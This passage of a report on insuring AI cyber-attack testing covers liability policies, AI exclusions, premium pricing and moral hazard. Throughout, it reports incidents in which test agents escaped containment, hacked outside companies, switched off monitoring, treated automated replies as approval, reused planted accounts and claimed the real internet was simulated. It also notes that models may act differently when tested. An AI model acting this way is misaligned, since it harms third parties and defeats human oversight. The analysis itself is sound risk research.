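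| Directors' and officers' (D&O) | A claim that the company's leaders did something wrong in managing it | The victim is suing over a hack, not over management |

**General liability** is the policy most businesses have, but it is poorly suited to hacking. The standard US form excludes damages for lost or corrupted electronic data, and insurers sell some of that cover separately, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Electronic Data Liability Coverage Form* (2015).

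The company could argue instead that it lost the use of its servers, which are tangible. Standard policies count loss of use of tangible property as property damage, even if nothing is physically broken. In *Eyeblaster v. Federal Insurance* (2010), a man claimed that an online advertising company's software had frozen his computer. A federal appeals court held that this was a loss of use of tangible property, so the insurer had to defend the advertising company.

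Insurers have narrowed their policies since then. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, added an exclusion in 2014 for access to or disclosure of confidential information, as Carlton Fields' *Standard CGL Policy Form Adds Data Breach Coverage Exclusion* reports. In 2023 it added a "Cyber Incident" exclusion. A general liability policy that includes both may not cover a developer for claims over a hijacked server.

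General liability matters more if agents injure a patient by shutting down hospital equipment. The standard data exclusion has an exception for bodily injury, but an insurer can remove it. *Cover for Cyber and Data* gives the example of an electrician who injures a patient by damaging data in a computer that controls medical equipment. Without the exception, the electrician has no cover, and neither would a developer whose agent did the same damage.

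**Cyber liability** cover is more promising, although insurers wrote it mainly for attacks on the policyholder's network rather than attacks from it. Chubb's form covers, among other things, claims over the policyholder's "neglect" that resulted in a network security failure. OpenAI could argue that its own security failed first, because its agents took control of Artifactory on its network and used it to get out. Anthropic would have a weaker argument, because its models went out through a connection that was already open. The result would depend on how the policy defines a security failure.

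Anthropic's policy might not protect its test contractor either. Chubb's form covers independent contractors only if they are individuals or one-person firms. A contractor the size of Irregular would need its own policy or a term adding it to Anthropic's.

Cyber insurance would cover little of the relief sought in the suits against OpenAI. Under Chubb's form, a request for an injunction counts as a claim, so the insurer could have to pay for lawyers in a case like LASST's. But the form excludes restitution, disgorgement and the cost of obeying an injunction. California law also bars insurers from covering penalties or restitution in an unfair competition suit by the Attorney General, and they have no duty to defend such a suit.

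**Technology E&O** covers mistakes in technology work. According to Fenwick, these policies could traditionally cover liability for software errors even if they didn't mention AI. However, they usually apply to products or services that the policyholder supplies to others, whereas OpenAI was testing its own models for its own purposes. According to a Lloyd's Market Association report summarised by Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, insurers also designed traditional E&O policies for human error rather than algorithm failures.

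The test contractor has a much better chance of using errors and omissions (E&O) cover, because running tests for developers is its business and a misconfigured test network is an ordinary human mistake. Some policies cover only claims by customers, so the contractor should check that its policy also covers claims by third parties. A developer that requires its contractor to carry $5 million of liability cover should specify E&O, because general liability cover might pay nothing after a hack.

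**D&O** (directors and officers) insurance protects a company's leaders. If shareholders brought a derivative suit, suing the leaders on the company's behalf and alleging that the board ignored warnings about escaping agents, the insurance could pay for the leaders' lawyers and a settlement. The settlement would normally go to the company, so Hugging Face would get nothing from it.

Public companies' D&O policies usually cover the company itself only against claims about its securities. Private companies' policies often cover the company against a wider range of claims, although many exclude claims over property damage and professional services. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore lose some cover by going public.

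### When the developer switched off the safeguards

An insurer would probably argue that the July attack was not an accident, because OpenAI had deliberately weakened its models' safeguards. Standard general liability policies exclude injury or damage "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured". California's Insurance Code also bars insurers from paying for a loss caused by the policyholder's wilful act, though it allows them to cover negligence.

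According to the National Law Review, the ordinary rules for interpreting policies favour policyholders in disputes over such exclusions. That seems right if the insurer's only evidence is the disabled safeguards, because OpenAI expected its agents to attack practice targets, but not Hugging Face.

A 2018 California Supreme Court decision, *Liberty Surplus v. Ledesma & Meyer*, supports OpenAI here. A construction firm's employee allegedly abused a student at a school where the firm was working, and the student sued the firm for carelessly hiring and supervising the employee. The court held that the abuse could be an accident from the firm's point of view even though the employee acted deliberately. An agent's deliberate break-in could likewise be an accident from its developer's point of view.

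The warnings of May and June threaten OpenAI's cover more than the disabled safeguards do. If staff knew that agents were getting into other people's systems and restarted the tests anyway, an insurer could argue that they expected more break-ins. The insurer could also examine what OpenAI disclosed when it bought or renewed its policies. Under Chubb's form, the insurer acts "in reliance upon the Application", and California law lets an insurer void a policy from the start if the buyer concealed something important, even unintentionally.

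A victim suing under section 502 needs evidence that the defendant acted knowingly, but that evidence could let the insurer refuse to pay. If the victim proves only negligence, the insurance stays in place, but the economic loss rule applies again. This matters less when the defendant is OpenAI or Anthropic, which could pay a few million dollars themselves. A victim suing a small test contractor should think carefully before alleging that the contractor acted knowingly.

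### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Most existing policies provide **silent cover**, meaning they neither mention nor exclude AI losses. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is silent (*AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of this risk is in cyber, professional and general liability policies, whose prices do not account for it.

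Silence usually helps the policyholder. It has to show that its loss fits the policy's ordinary terms, but the insurer then has to find an exclusion that applies. Insurers have responded by adding exclusions for AI. ISO, which belongs to the data company Verisk, published optional forms in July 2025 for use from January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three of them:

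- **CG 40 47** excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes libel and some invasions of privacy.
- **CG 40 48** excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** excludes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a business's products and completed work.

All three apply to generative AI. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 35 08, defines this as a trained system with "the ability to create content or responses", including code, and every model in the 2026 incidents fits that definition. CG 35 08 would probably not affect a developer's in-house tests, because the developer has not yet sold a product. CG 40 47 would remove cover for the injured hospital patient but would change little for Hugging Face, because general liability barely covered its losses anyway.

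The wording of CG 35 08 is not limited to the policyholder's own AI. If CG 40 47 uses the same language, a victim that has never used AI could also lose coverage. Suppose an escaped agent shuts down a hospital's equipment and a patient sues the hospital for having no backup. The hospital's insurer could refuse to pay because the injury arose out of generative AI, even though the AI belonged to a developer the hospital had never dealt with. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports a related complaint that the definitions insurers have filed do not distinguish a business's internal AI tools from outside AI services.

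Whether an exclusion applies can also depend on the words before "generative AI". Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* contrasts exclusions of claims "for" a particular loss with exclusions of claims "arising out of" AI output. If a victim accuses a developer of failing to monitor a test, an exclusion of claims "for" AI output might not apply, because the claim is for poor supervision by people. But the claim does arise out of what the AI did, so the "arising out of" wording could exclude it. California courts usually require only a slight causal connection for "arising out of", although they also read exclusions narrowly.

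Some insurers have gone further than ISO. Policyholder Pulse quotes a Hamilton exclusion for claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI. Berkley has introduced what the trade calls an absolute AI exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies. Berkley's definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs (Crawford 2026, *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*), so it applies even to email spam filters.

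The Hindustan Times reports that Verisk is also considering exclusions for agentic AI. ISO's definition already seems to include an agent built on a model that writes code, so a separate form may be most useful to an insurer willing to cover chatbots but not agents.

### How many exclusions are in use

Bloomberg Law reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives a fuller account of what seems to be the review behind that figure. The review found 4,078 state-level records up to 31 July, of which 2,369 were already in force, and they covered several kinds of policy besides general liability.

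These numbers measure how many exclusions insurers have permission to use, not how many policies contain them. AIG, for example, says it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, but AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had no plans to use its AI exclusions. The review also left out most policies from insurers that do not have to file their wording with state regulators. Large companies with unusual risks often buy from these insurers, so the count is a poor guide to what OpenAI's or Anthropic's policies exclude.

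The trend extends beyond the United States. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) reports that insurers in Australia have begun adding AI exclusions and sub-limits (lower limits for one kind of loss) to cyber, professional indemnity and D&O policies.

Bloomberg Law advises policyholders to worry more about older exclusions for cyber incidents, data and professional services. That is good advice for AI tests, because the ordinary data exclusion weakens a claim like Hugging Face's more than any of the new AI forms does.

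### Why insurers and their customers disagree

Insurers argue that they cannot keep covering a risk they never priced. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions, underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". On this view, a business is better off with a liability policy that excludes AI than unable to buy one at all.

Correlated losses worry insurers even more. According to AI Central, Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company, but would find it harder to absorb thousands of simultaneous claims caused by a fault in a widely used model. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments.

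This is a better reason to exclude released models than to exclude models under test, because a test normally involves one developer and no customers. But a test can still affect many policyholders. Anthropic's internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one of them.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes the exclusions, which is unsurprising because it represents insurance buyers. Nick Studer, who runs its insurance brokerage, wrote to leading insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would lead to more disputes. However, he also conceded that agentic AI creates "genuinely novel exposures". According to the Hindustan Times, Marsh will advise clients to look for cover elsewhere if an insurer imposes the exclusions.

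Policyholders' lawyers object that insurers are excluding AI from ordinary policies while trying to sell separate AI policies (Jones Day, *"A-Eye" On Coverage*, 2026). Insurers did something similar with cyber risk, but cyber policies were already available when ISO addressed that risk in its general liability forms. Rosanes reports that the review found no comparable policy with state-approved wording to replace the AI cover that building contractors are losing.

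Nobody knows yet how courts will interpret the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July that no leading case had tested them, and she expects early disputes over D&O and E&O policies.

### Policies written for AI

A few insurers sell AI policies. Munich Re covers errors by AI models, and Armilla, an agency that deals only in AI insurance, sells policies backed by several insurers and reinsurers, according to *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* (Araullo, 2026). These policies' limits are small compared with what a frontier developer might owe, but they could easily exceed the $2.2 million in the example.

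Policy wording could be a bigger obstacle to payment than coverage limits. Bloomberg Law reports that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model, one the policyholder listed in advance, and only when it does its declared job. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder cannot explain.

OpenAI's internal research model would be hard to cover under such a policy. OpenAI could have listed it, but developers produce many versions of a model, and an insurer might dispute whether the listing covered the version that escaped. The same dispute could arise over GPT-5.6 Sol if the policy listed the version on sale and OpenAI tested one with fewer safeguards.

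If OpenAI had declared that the model would attack practice targets, the insurer could also argue that attacking Hugging Face fell outside the declared purpose. OpenAI would reply that it used the model only for the test and bought the insurance in case the test went wrong. OpenAI has the better argument, because a policy that covered the model only while it stayed within the test would be almost worthless.

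A black-box exclusion might defeat the claim whatever the declaration contained. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior", and developers cannot fully explain their models' behaviour either. A policy that covers only the model's errors might also not pay when a hacking agent breaks into a real company, because the agent has, in a sense, performed its task too well rather than made an error.

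Insurers also often assess an AI system by running simulations to see how often it goes wrong. A developer may be running the hacking test on a new model to learn the same thing, so the insurer would want the test's results before agreeing to cover it. The insurer could instead rely on results from earlier models and an inspection of the containment.

An insurer could cover tests by listing the testing programme in the policy instead of each model. The policy would cover any model, released or not, that the developer or its contractor ran in that programme, and would state whether training runs counted. An agent's unauthorised access to a third party's system would trigger cover, so the parties would not have to argue about whose network security had failed.

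Ordinary general liability policies often include a small amount of medical payments cover, which pays an injured visitor's medical bills whoever was at fault. An insurer could offer similar no-fault cover for the clean-up costs of a third party hacked during AI testing. If OpenAI had bought that cover before July, Hugging Face could have sent its forensic bill to OpenAI's insurer without suing OpenAI or proving what anyone there knew.

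## How a premium could be set by capability and autonomy

An insurer that offered to pay for the clean-up after AI tests would have to decide what to charge. It would start with the **expected loss**, the average amount it expects to pay out in a year:

expected loss = exposure × incident frequency × average cost of an incident

Exposure is the amount of risky activity. An insurer could measure it in test runs or in agent-hours, the total time that agents spend running. Frequency is the number of incidents per run or per agent-hour. The premium has to be higher than the expected loss because the insurer has expenses, wants a profit, and its estimate of the loss may be wrong.

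Car insurers can estimate how often claims will occur from millions of past ones. Nobody has a record like that for AI tests, but Anthropic has published enough about its own tests to work out a rough premium.

### A price from Anthropic's records

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which a model could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents. That is 2.1 incidents per 100,000 runs.

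Suppose a developer plans 50,000 similar runs next year, and that an average incident costs $2 million, a little less than the file-storage company's $2.2 million. The developer should expect about 1.05 incidents, for a loss of about $2.1 million. If 40% of the premium goes to expenses and profit, the other 60% must cover that loss, so the premium is $2.1 million divided by 0.6, or about $3.5 million.

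That comes to $70 a run, which a frontier developer could probably afford. A typical run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 in one of the hardest hacking tests of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The $2 million is the weakest number in the calculation, because nobody has published what any of the 2026 incidents cost. The calculation also assumes that the insurer pays for every incident, whoever was at fault. If a liability policy paid in only 30% of cases, because the other victims had no valid claim, the premium would fall to about $1.1 million, plus an amount for legal costs.

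The frequency depends on what the insurer counts. Three incidents involved six runs, because four runs attacked the same company. The malicious package in another incident ran on 15 systems, and each owner could make a claim. The policy would have to state whether those claims counted as one incident or 15.

The premium depends even more on which runs the incidents are divided by. Anthropic found its fourth incident in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is less than one per 100 million, which would cut the developer's premium from $3.5 million to about $1,400. But the larger search included training environments and many tests unrelated to hacking, so an insurer covering hacking tests would need a rate calculated from those tests alone.

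A longer run gives an agent more chances to do damage, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. But charging by the agent-hour instead of by the run would penalise slow models. In the test that cost $168 a run with GPT-6.2 Astra, that model typically took 15.4 hours, while the older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6, as Help Net Security reports. The premium for the same test would be almost three times as high for the older model, although it is not the more dangerous of the two. A price per run, with a surcharge for very long runs, would avoid most of this problem.

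### Charging for uncertainty

Three incidents are too few to give a reliable rate. If they follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events, a count of three is consistent with a true average between about 0.6 and 8.8 (a 95% interval), which is a 14-fold range.

| | Low end | Best estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per 141,006 runs | 0.6 | 3 | 8.8 |
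| Incidents per 100,000 runs | 0.4 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Expected loss for 50,000 runs | $0.4 million | $2.1 million | $6.2 million |
| Premium | $0.7 million | $3.5 million | $10.4 million |

If the true rate is at the high end, an insurer that charges $3.5 million will pay out $6.2 million in an average year. The uncertainty is probably wider than the table shows, because the incidents all happened in tests built by the same contractor and so were not independent.

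Insurers therefore add a charge for uncertainty. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) add a fraction of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, which actuaries call CVaR95. They price individual tasks, but the same method works for a year of tests. Even if the rate of 2.1 per 100,000 is exactly right, the developer's losses will vary by chance from year to year, and in the worst 5% of years they will average about $7.2 million. If the insurer adds an eighth of that, or $0.9 million, to the expected loss of $2.1 million, the total is $3 million. Dividing that by 0.6 gives a premium of $5 million.

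### Four rating factors

A premium based only on the average rate would charge a careful developer as much per run as a careless one. Insurers deal with this through **rating factors**, numbers that raise or lower the average rate for a particular customer. For AI tests, the formula could be:

frequency = base rate × capability × autonomy × containment × monitoring

A factor of 1 means the developer's tests resemble those used to calculate the base rate. In Anthropic's case, the models ran without their usual safeguards, nobody watched the logs live, and some machines that should have been offline were connected to the internet.

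**Capability** should be measured by hacking tests that an outside body runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

An insurer needs to score both what a model can do and what it is inclined to do, because the two differ. A newer model is not necessarily riskier to insure. When Anthropic recreated its most worrying incident as a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

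**Autonomy** is easier to measure, because the developer chooses it. The insurer can read the test's configuration to see which tools and permissions the agents have, how many run at once, how long they may run and when a human must approve an action. Mondaq reports that insurers are beginning to distinguish supervised AI from systems that run with little or no human intervention.

The insurer also has to check that a person actually gives the approval. In AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. A developer that answers permission requests with such automated replies should not get a discount for human oversight.

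An engineer working for the insurer could inspect containment by trying to reach the internet from the test machines before a test starts, then checking the network logs for outside traffic after it ends.

The best measure of **monitoring** is the time from an agent's first forbidden action until someone stops it. In a July test by AISI, staff stopped every run within an hour of a security alert, but the agents had started misbehaving three days earlier, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. An insurer that counted only the time from alert to shutdown would give far too large a discount.

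An insurer could stage a fake escape and time the response, or replay the logs of old incidents. Anthropic used the second method to test its own monitors. Its new live monitors reliably caught the dangerous behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning.

With invented factors, two developers that each plan 50,000 runs might get these quotes:

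| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1: similar to the models in Anthropic's audit | 2: a stronger model |
| Autonomy | 0.8: runs stop after 12 hours | 1.5: many agents, running for days |
| Containment | 0.25: outside engineers confirmed that the machines are offline | 3: open internet |
| Monitoring | 0.5: staff can stop a run within minutes | 1: nobody watches live |
| All four multiplied | 0.1 | 9 |
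| Expected loss | $0.21 million | $19 million |
| Premium, without an uncertainty charge | $0.35 million | $32 million |

Developer B would pay 90 times as much as Developer A. Existing insurers vary their prices much less. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. An insurer that calculated its base rate from only three incidents would probably start with a similarly narrow range of premiums and refuse to cover Developer B.

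Multiplying the factors also assumes that their effects are independent, which is doubtful. Containment that holds a weak model may not hold a strong one, as OpenAI found when its agents got through Artifactory using new flaws. Monitoring has the same problem if a model can persuade the monitor to let it proceed. The discounts for containment and monitoring should therefore shrink as capability rises.

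### What the AISI results can and cannot tell an insurer

AISI's published rates look much worse than Anthropic's. In its July test, with internet access on and cyber classifiers off, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, nearly 4,000 times Anthropic's rate. If the developer in the example used this rate, 50,000 runs would produce about 4,100 incidents, and at $2 million each the expected loss would be $8.2 billion.

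The two rates measure different events. Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations. AISI also counted milder actions, such as trying to trick real people into running malicious code, and found no evidence of real-world harm. The conditions differed too, because AISI's agents were meant to have internet access. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as impossible without leaving the permitted area.

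Comparing models in the same test is more useful. Mythos 5 did something forbidden in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, while the other five models did nothing forbidden in their combined 44 runs. The nine runs were not independent, though, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

AISI's simulations of supply-chain attacks, in which an agent slips malicious code into software that other people install, give another comparison. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. An insurer that already had a loss record for Sol might use the ratio of Astra's rate to Sol's, about 4.6, as a starting point for Astra's factor. A rate of zero in these runs doesn't justify insuring GPT-5.5 for free.

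A ratio of 4.6 in a simulation doesn't mean that Astra will cause 4.6 times the losses. In a real attack, other people have a chance to stop the agent, as a human maintainer did in AISI's July incident by refusing the malicious code. The ratio also doesn't measure the cost of the attacks that succeed. How often Astra attacks also depends on its instructions. When AISI stated more clearly which systems were in scope, Astra attacked other systems only occasionally.

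The ranking of models can reverse from one kind of test to another. OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in browsing and office work. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that in other AISI hacking tests, Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Yet a later Mythos model was responsible for nearly all the trouble in July. An insurer that covers hacking tests should use the results of several hacking tests and ignore how well the model behaves in office work.

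### Three proposals for pricing agents

Three papers from 2026 propose ways to price the risk of AI agents. All three cover agents that businesses use in their work, so only part of each applies to frontier AI testing.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout and colleagues, uses essentially the same formula for expected loss. Its contributors include people from insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI. The report suggests estimating frequency by simulating an agent's job many times and counting the failures. An insurer would use these counts until it had enough claims data to replace them. To estimate severity, the insurer would look at the cost of similar incidents that did not involve AI, and have experts attack the system to see how much damage they could make it do.

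This part of the proposal suits tests well because developers already run their models thousands of times and keep the results. But the report only proposes a plan, and nobody has yet shown that failure rates in simulations predict insurance claims.

The second proposal prices each action separately. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a system in which an agent starts with a fixed reserve that works like a budget for risk. Before the agent does anything with an outside effect, software places the action in one of seven classes, from reading data to making commitments to outsiders. For the riskier classes, the software sets a cautious price by comparing the action with a safe alternative. If the reserve can cover the price, the action goes ahead and the reserve shrinks. Otherwise, the agent must take the safe alternative, such as recording a proposed deletion without carrying it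 out.

Suppose an agent has a reserve of 1,000 units and attempts two deletions, priced at 300 and 800. The software allows the first, which leaves 700, and records the second without carrying it out.

Chen tried the system on database changes, customer refunds, and records of agents handling retail and airline customers. The reserve needed to let agents carry out half of their proposed actions varied 22-fold between these settings, from 289 to 6,457 units. Chen also let three AI models propose changes to a live database. With a small reserve, the system prevented losses with all three, but the models differed in how many further risky actions they proposed after a refusal.

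Persistence could be a useful rating factor for tests. When Mythos 5 could not get a free phone number for its malicious package, it tried several ways of finding money to pay for one. A developer could measure persistence without giving the model internet access, by counting how often it keeps trying after being refused.

The rest of Chen's system would need changes. It charges nothing for reading data, though it separately limits the amount, and reading a stranger's database is much of the harm in a break-in. It would also have to distinguish practice targets from real ones. An agent that escaped from the test environment might also escape from the pricing software.

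The third proposal, by Xu and colleagues, prices an agent's work from its **trace**, the log of everything it did. Software scores each action on five features, including how hard it is to reverse and how much it could affect. It combines the scores with the value of the customer's assets to estimate the chance and size of a claim, then applies the policy's terms. For example, if a loss is $2 million, the deductible is $500,000 and the customer bears 10% of the rest, the insurer pays $1.35 million.

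In the paper's main result, from 25,000 simulated tasks, charging every customer of an AI product the same price gave an average error of $17,700 per task, while pricing from traces and customer details reduced it to $569. This is limited evidence of how accurate the pricing would be in practice, because the paper's own rules also produced the "correct" losses, and an insurer with real claims would not know the rules in advance.

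The results from real traces are more modest. On 5,000 traces of coding agents, the risk score was only moderately good at telling failures from successes, scoring 0.637 where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On 1,000 real traces, the paper estimates that using the scores to decide when to review or stop an agent would reduce the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. Those losses are again estimates, since no insurer has a record of claims for these agents.

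Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer can price an agent only if it has a defined role, with a fixed kind of task and limited permissions, so that its traces are comparable. A hacking test fits this description unusually well because the developer gives thousands of agents the same task. The part of the method that deals with the customer fits badly because it's impossible to know whose assets a test will put at risk until an agent escapes and picks a target, whereas a business that uses an agent knows which of its own assets are at risk.

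### Why insurers might refuse to quote

Many insurers would say they have too little loss history to set any price. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in the summer that disclosures by two developers did not establish an industry pattern. More developers have reported incidents since then, but the total is still tiny by insurance standards.

An insurer can learn more from each incident by re-running it. When Anthropic re-ran its internal research model from earlier points in that model's incident, the model usually carried on attacking, so it may have stopped in the real case only by luck. An insurer that looked only at the damage would therefore underestimate the risk. Near misses also help an insurer see risk that the damage doesn't reflect. Neither re-runs nor near misses give any information about costs, so the $2 million would remain a guess.

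Rare, enormous losses are a different problem because they can dominate the average without appearing in the record. If one incident in 1,000 cost $1 billion and the rest cost $2 million each, the average would be about $3 million, and the premium in the example would rise by half. At 2.1 incidents per 100,000 runs, a developer would need almost 50 million runs to have 1,000 incidents, so the insurer could not expect to learn from experience how often such losses occur.

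Insurers usually solve this by limiting what they pay per incident. With a limit of $10 million, the $1 billion disaster would cost the insurer only $10 million and add about $8,000 to the average. The insurer can therefore sell a useful policy without knowing how bad the worst case is, but someone else has to bear the loss above the limit.

**Models also change during a policy year.** A policy priced in July on tests of GPT-5.6 Sol could have been covering GPT-6 Astra by September. If Astra accounted for half of the year's runs and really caused 4.6 times as many incidents, the expected loss in the example would rise from $2.1 million to $6 million, well above the $3.5 million premium.

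Trout and colleagues recommend frequent re-testing, perhaps every quarter. Re-testing whenever the developer starts using a new model would be better, since a dangerous one could appear the day after a quarterly review. The insurer could charge a provisional rate based on the previous model and adjust it when the results arrived. AISI concedes that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. An insurer that fixed its price for a year would also be too slow to account for new capabilities.

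**One fault can also affect many policyholders at once.** Suppose an insurer covers many developers, and each costs it $2 million in a normal year. Each year also carries a 2% chance of a shared fault that would raise the cost to $20 million per developer. Selling more policies evens out the ordinary variation in claims, but the insurer will still pay $20 million per developer in about one year out of 50. Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

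Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all using the same contractor, so an insurer that had covered all four might have mistaken them for four separate risks. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes Anthropic's incidents as a problem in the supply chain for tests, not four independent failures by models. Insurers can ask which contractors and software each developer uses, and limit how much cover they sell to developers that share a contractor or software. That would be hard because there are few developers to spread the risk across and few contractors to choose from.

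A more unusual objection is that models may behave differently when tested, so a good score could be misleading. Help Net Security reports that AISI considers this the main limitation of its supply-chain simulations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not prove that a model is reliable in other settings.

This is a serious problem for insuring an agent that will work in a bank, but less so for insuring tests, because the behaviour the insurer wants to predict also takes place in a test. Anthropic's models caused much of their damage while stating that the real internet was a simulation. The insurer therefore needs to know what a model does when it believes, or claims to believe, that nothing around it is real, and a simulation is a reasonable place to find out. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, the two newer models took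 harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which should still concern an insurer of tests.

The hardest objection to answer is that insurers would depend on the developers' own data. For ordinary businesses, Trout and colleagues suggest that the insurer get usage records from the company that supplies the AI model, which gives it a partly independent check on the business it insures. When a developer tests its own model, the supplier and the insured business are the same company, so the insurer loses that check.

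Even an honest developer can get its data wrong, as Anthropic did when its first search missed an incident. A developer that had never searched its records would have reported no incidents, and an insurer that accepted this would have set its premium lower than Anthropic's. Insurers should therefore ask how a developer searched, and treat "no known incidents" as missing information if it hasn't searched.

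American insurers base workers' compensation premiums on an employer's estimated payroll, then audit the actual payroll after the year ends. An AI insurer could similarly audit the number of runs and which models were used. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. An insurer could also require similar access for an outside investigator of its choice as a condition of cover.

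The largest discounts should depend on records that the developer doesn't control. If a developer tests its models on rented machines, the cloud company's network logs would show whether any model contacted the outside world. The developer would find those logs harder to alter than its own, and its agents probably would too.

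## Whether insurance makes testing safer

If an insurer pays for the damage that escaped agents do, the developer has less reason to prevent it, an effect economists call **moral hazard**. But because the insurer's own money is at stake, it may push the developer to be more careful. According to Trout, insurance reduces harm, compared with having no insurance, only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard.

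### What the insurer has to improve on

In the hacking test from the monitoring example, agents have a 10% chance of escaping and doing $20 million of damage. Monitoring costs $1 million and cuts the chance to 2%. Suppose that the developer has to pay for any damage, however careful it was, and that the insurer has no expenses or profit.

| Situation | Does the developer monitor? | Expected damage per test |
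|---|---|---|
| No insurance, and the developer judges the risk correctly | Yes | $0.4 million |
| Full cover at the same price with or without monitoring | No | $2 million |
| Full cover, but only if the developer monitors | Yes | $0.4 million |
| No insurance, and the developer thinks escapes are ten times rarer than they are | No | $2 million |
| Full cover for that developer, at $2 million without monitoring or $0.4 million with it | Yes | $0.4 million |

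In the second row, the developer saves $1 million by not monitoring, and the expected damage to strangers rises by $1.6 million. The insurer in the third row prevents that, but only undoes a problem its own cover would have caused. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two American law professors, argued in 2022 that insurers rarely achieve more than this, which they consider damage control rather than regulation.

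The last two rows show how an insurer could make testing safer. A developer that underestimates the risk thinks monitoring would prevent only $160,000 of damage, so it doesn't pay for monitoring. An insurer that judges the risk correctly can offer a $1.6 million discount for monitoring, which makes the monitoring worth buying. Insurance can therefore make testing safer only if the developer would take too little care without it.

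This developer probably wouldn't buy the policy, because it expects to lose only $200,000 per test and even the discounted premium looks too expensive. That is one reason Trout thinks the law may have to make insurance compulsory.

The insurer's incentive also depends on liability law. If the developer had to compensate victims in only 30% of cases, monitoring would save the insurer $480,000 per test, too little to fund a discount that covers the $1 million cost. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI criticise the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025) for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they impose on others. The comments argue that insurance probably won't work without liability.

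### An insurer's tools

Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, list seven ways in which liability insurers try to influence risk, including pricing, research and dealings with regulators. These are the tools that would matter most in a test programme:

| Tool | What it could mean for AI tests |
|---|---|
| Deductible | The developer pays the first $500,000 of each break-in |
| Individual pricing | Tests on isolated machines cost less to insure |
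| Audits | The insurer's engineers visit unannounced and try to reach the internet from the test network |
| Conditions of cover | Cover lapses if live monitoring is off |
| Refusal | The insurer won't cover hacking tests that rely on one piece of software for containment |
| Safety research | The insurer pays for a standard isolated test network that all its customers can use |

The deductible is probably the weakest of these. Abraham and Schwarcz object that it is simply the uninsured part of a loss. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour considerably, citing a health insurance experiment. But a patient paying towards a doctor's appointment is in a very different position from a company as rich as Anthropic.

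A condition of cover could do more. For example, a policy could cover a test only while a live monitor is running and someone is available to stop the agents. A developer that restarted its tests without monitoring that could catch another escape, as OpenAI did on 7 July, would then be uninsured.

A policy that requires monitoring would be better if cover lapsed only when staff switched the monitor off, or when they failed to stop the test soon after monitoring was lost. California's complaint says that agents turned off monitoring while OpenAI was using them internally. If cover lapsed whenever the monitor was off, an agent could end it by switching the monitor off just before doing the damage.

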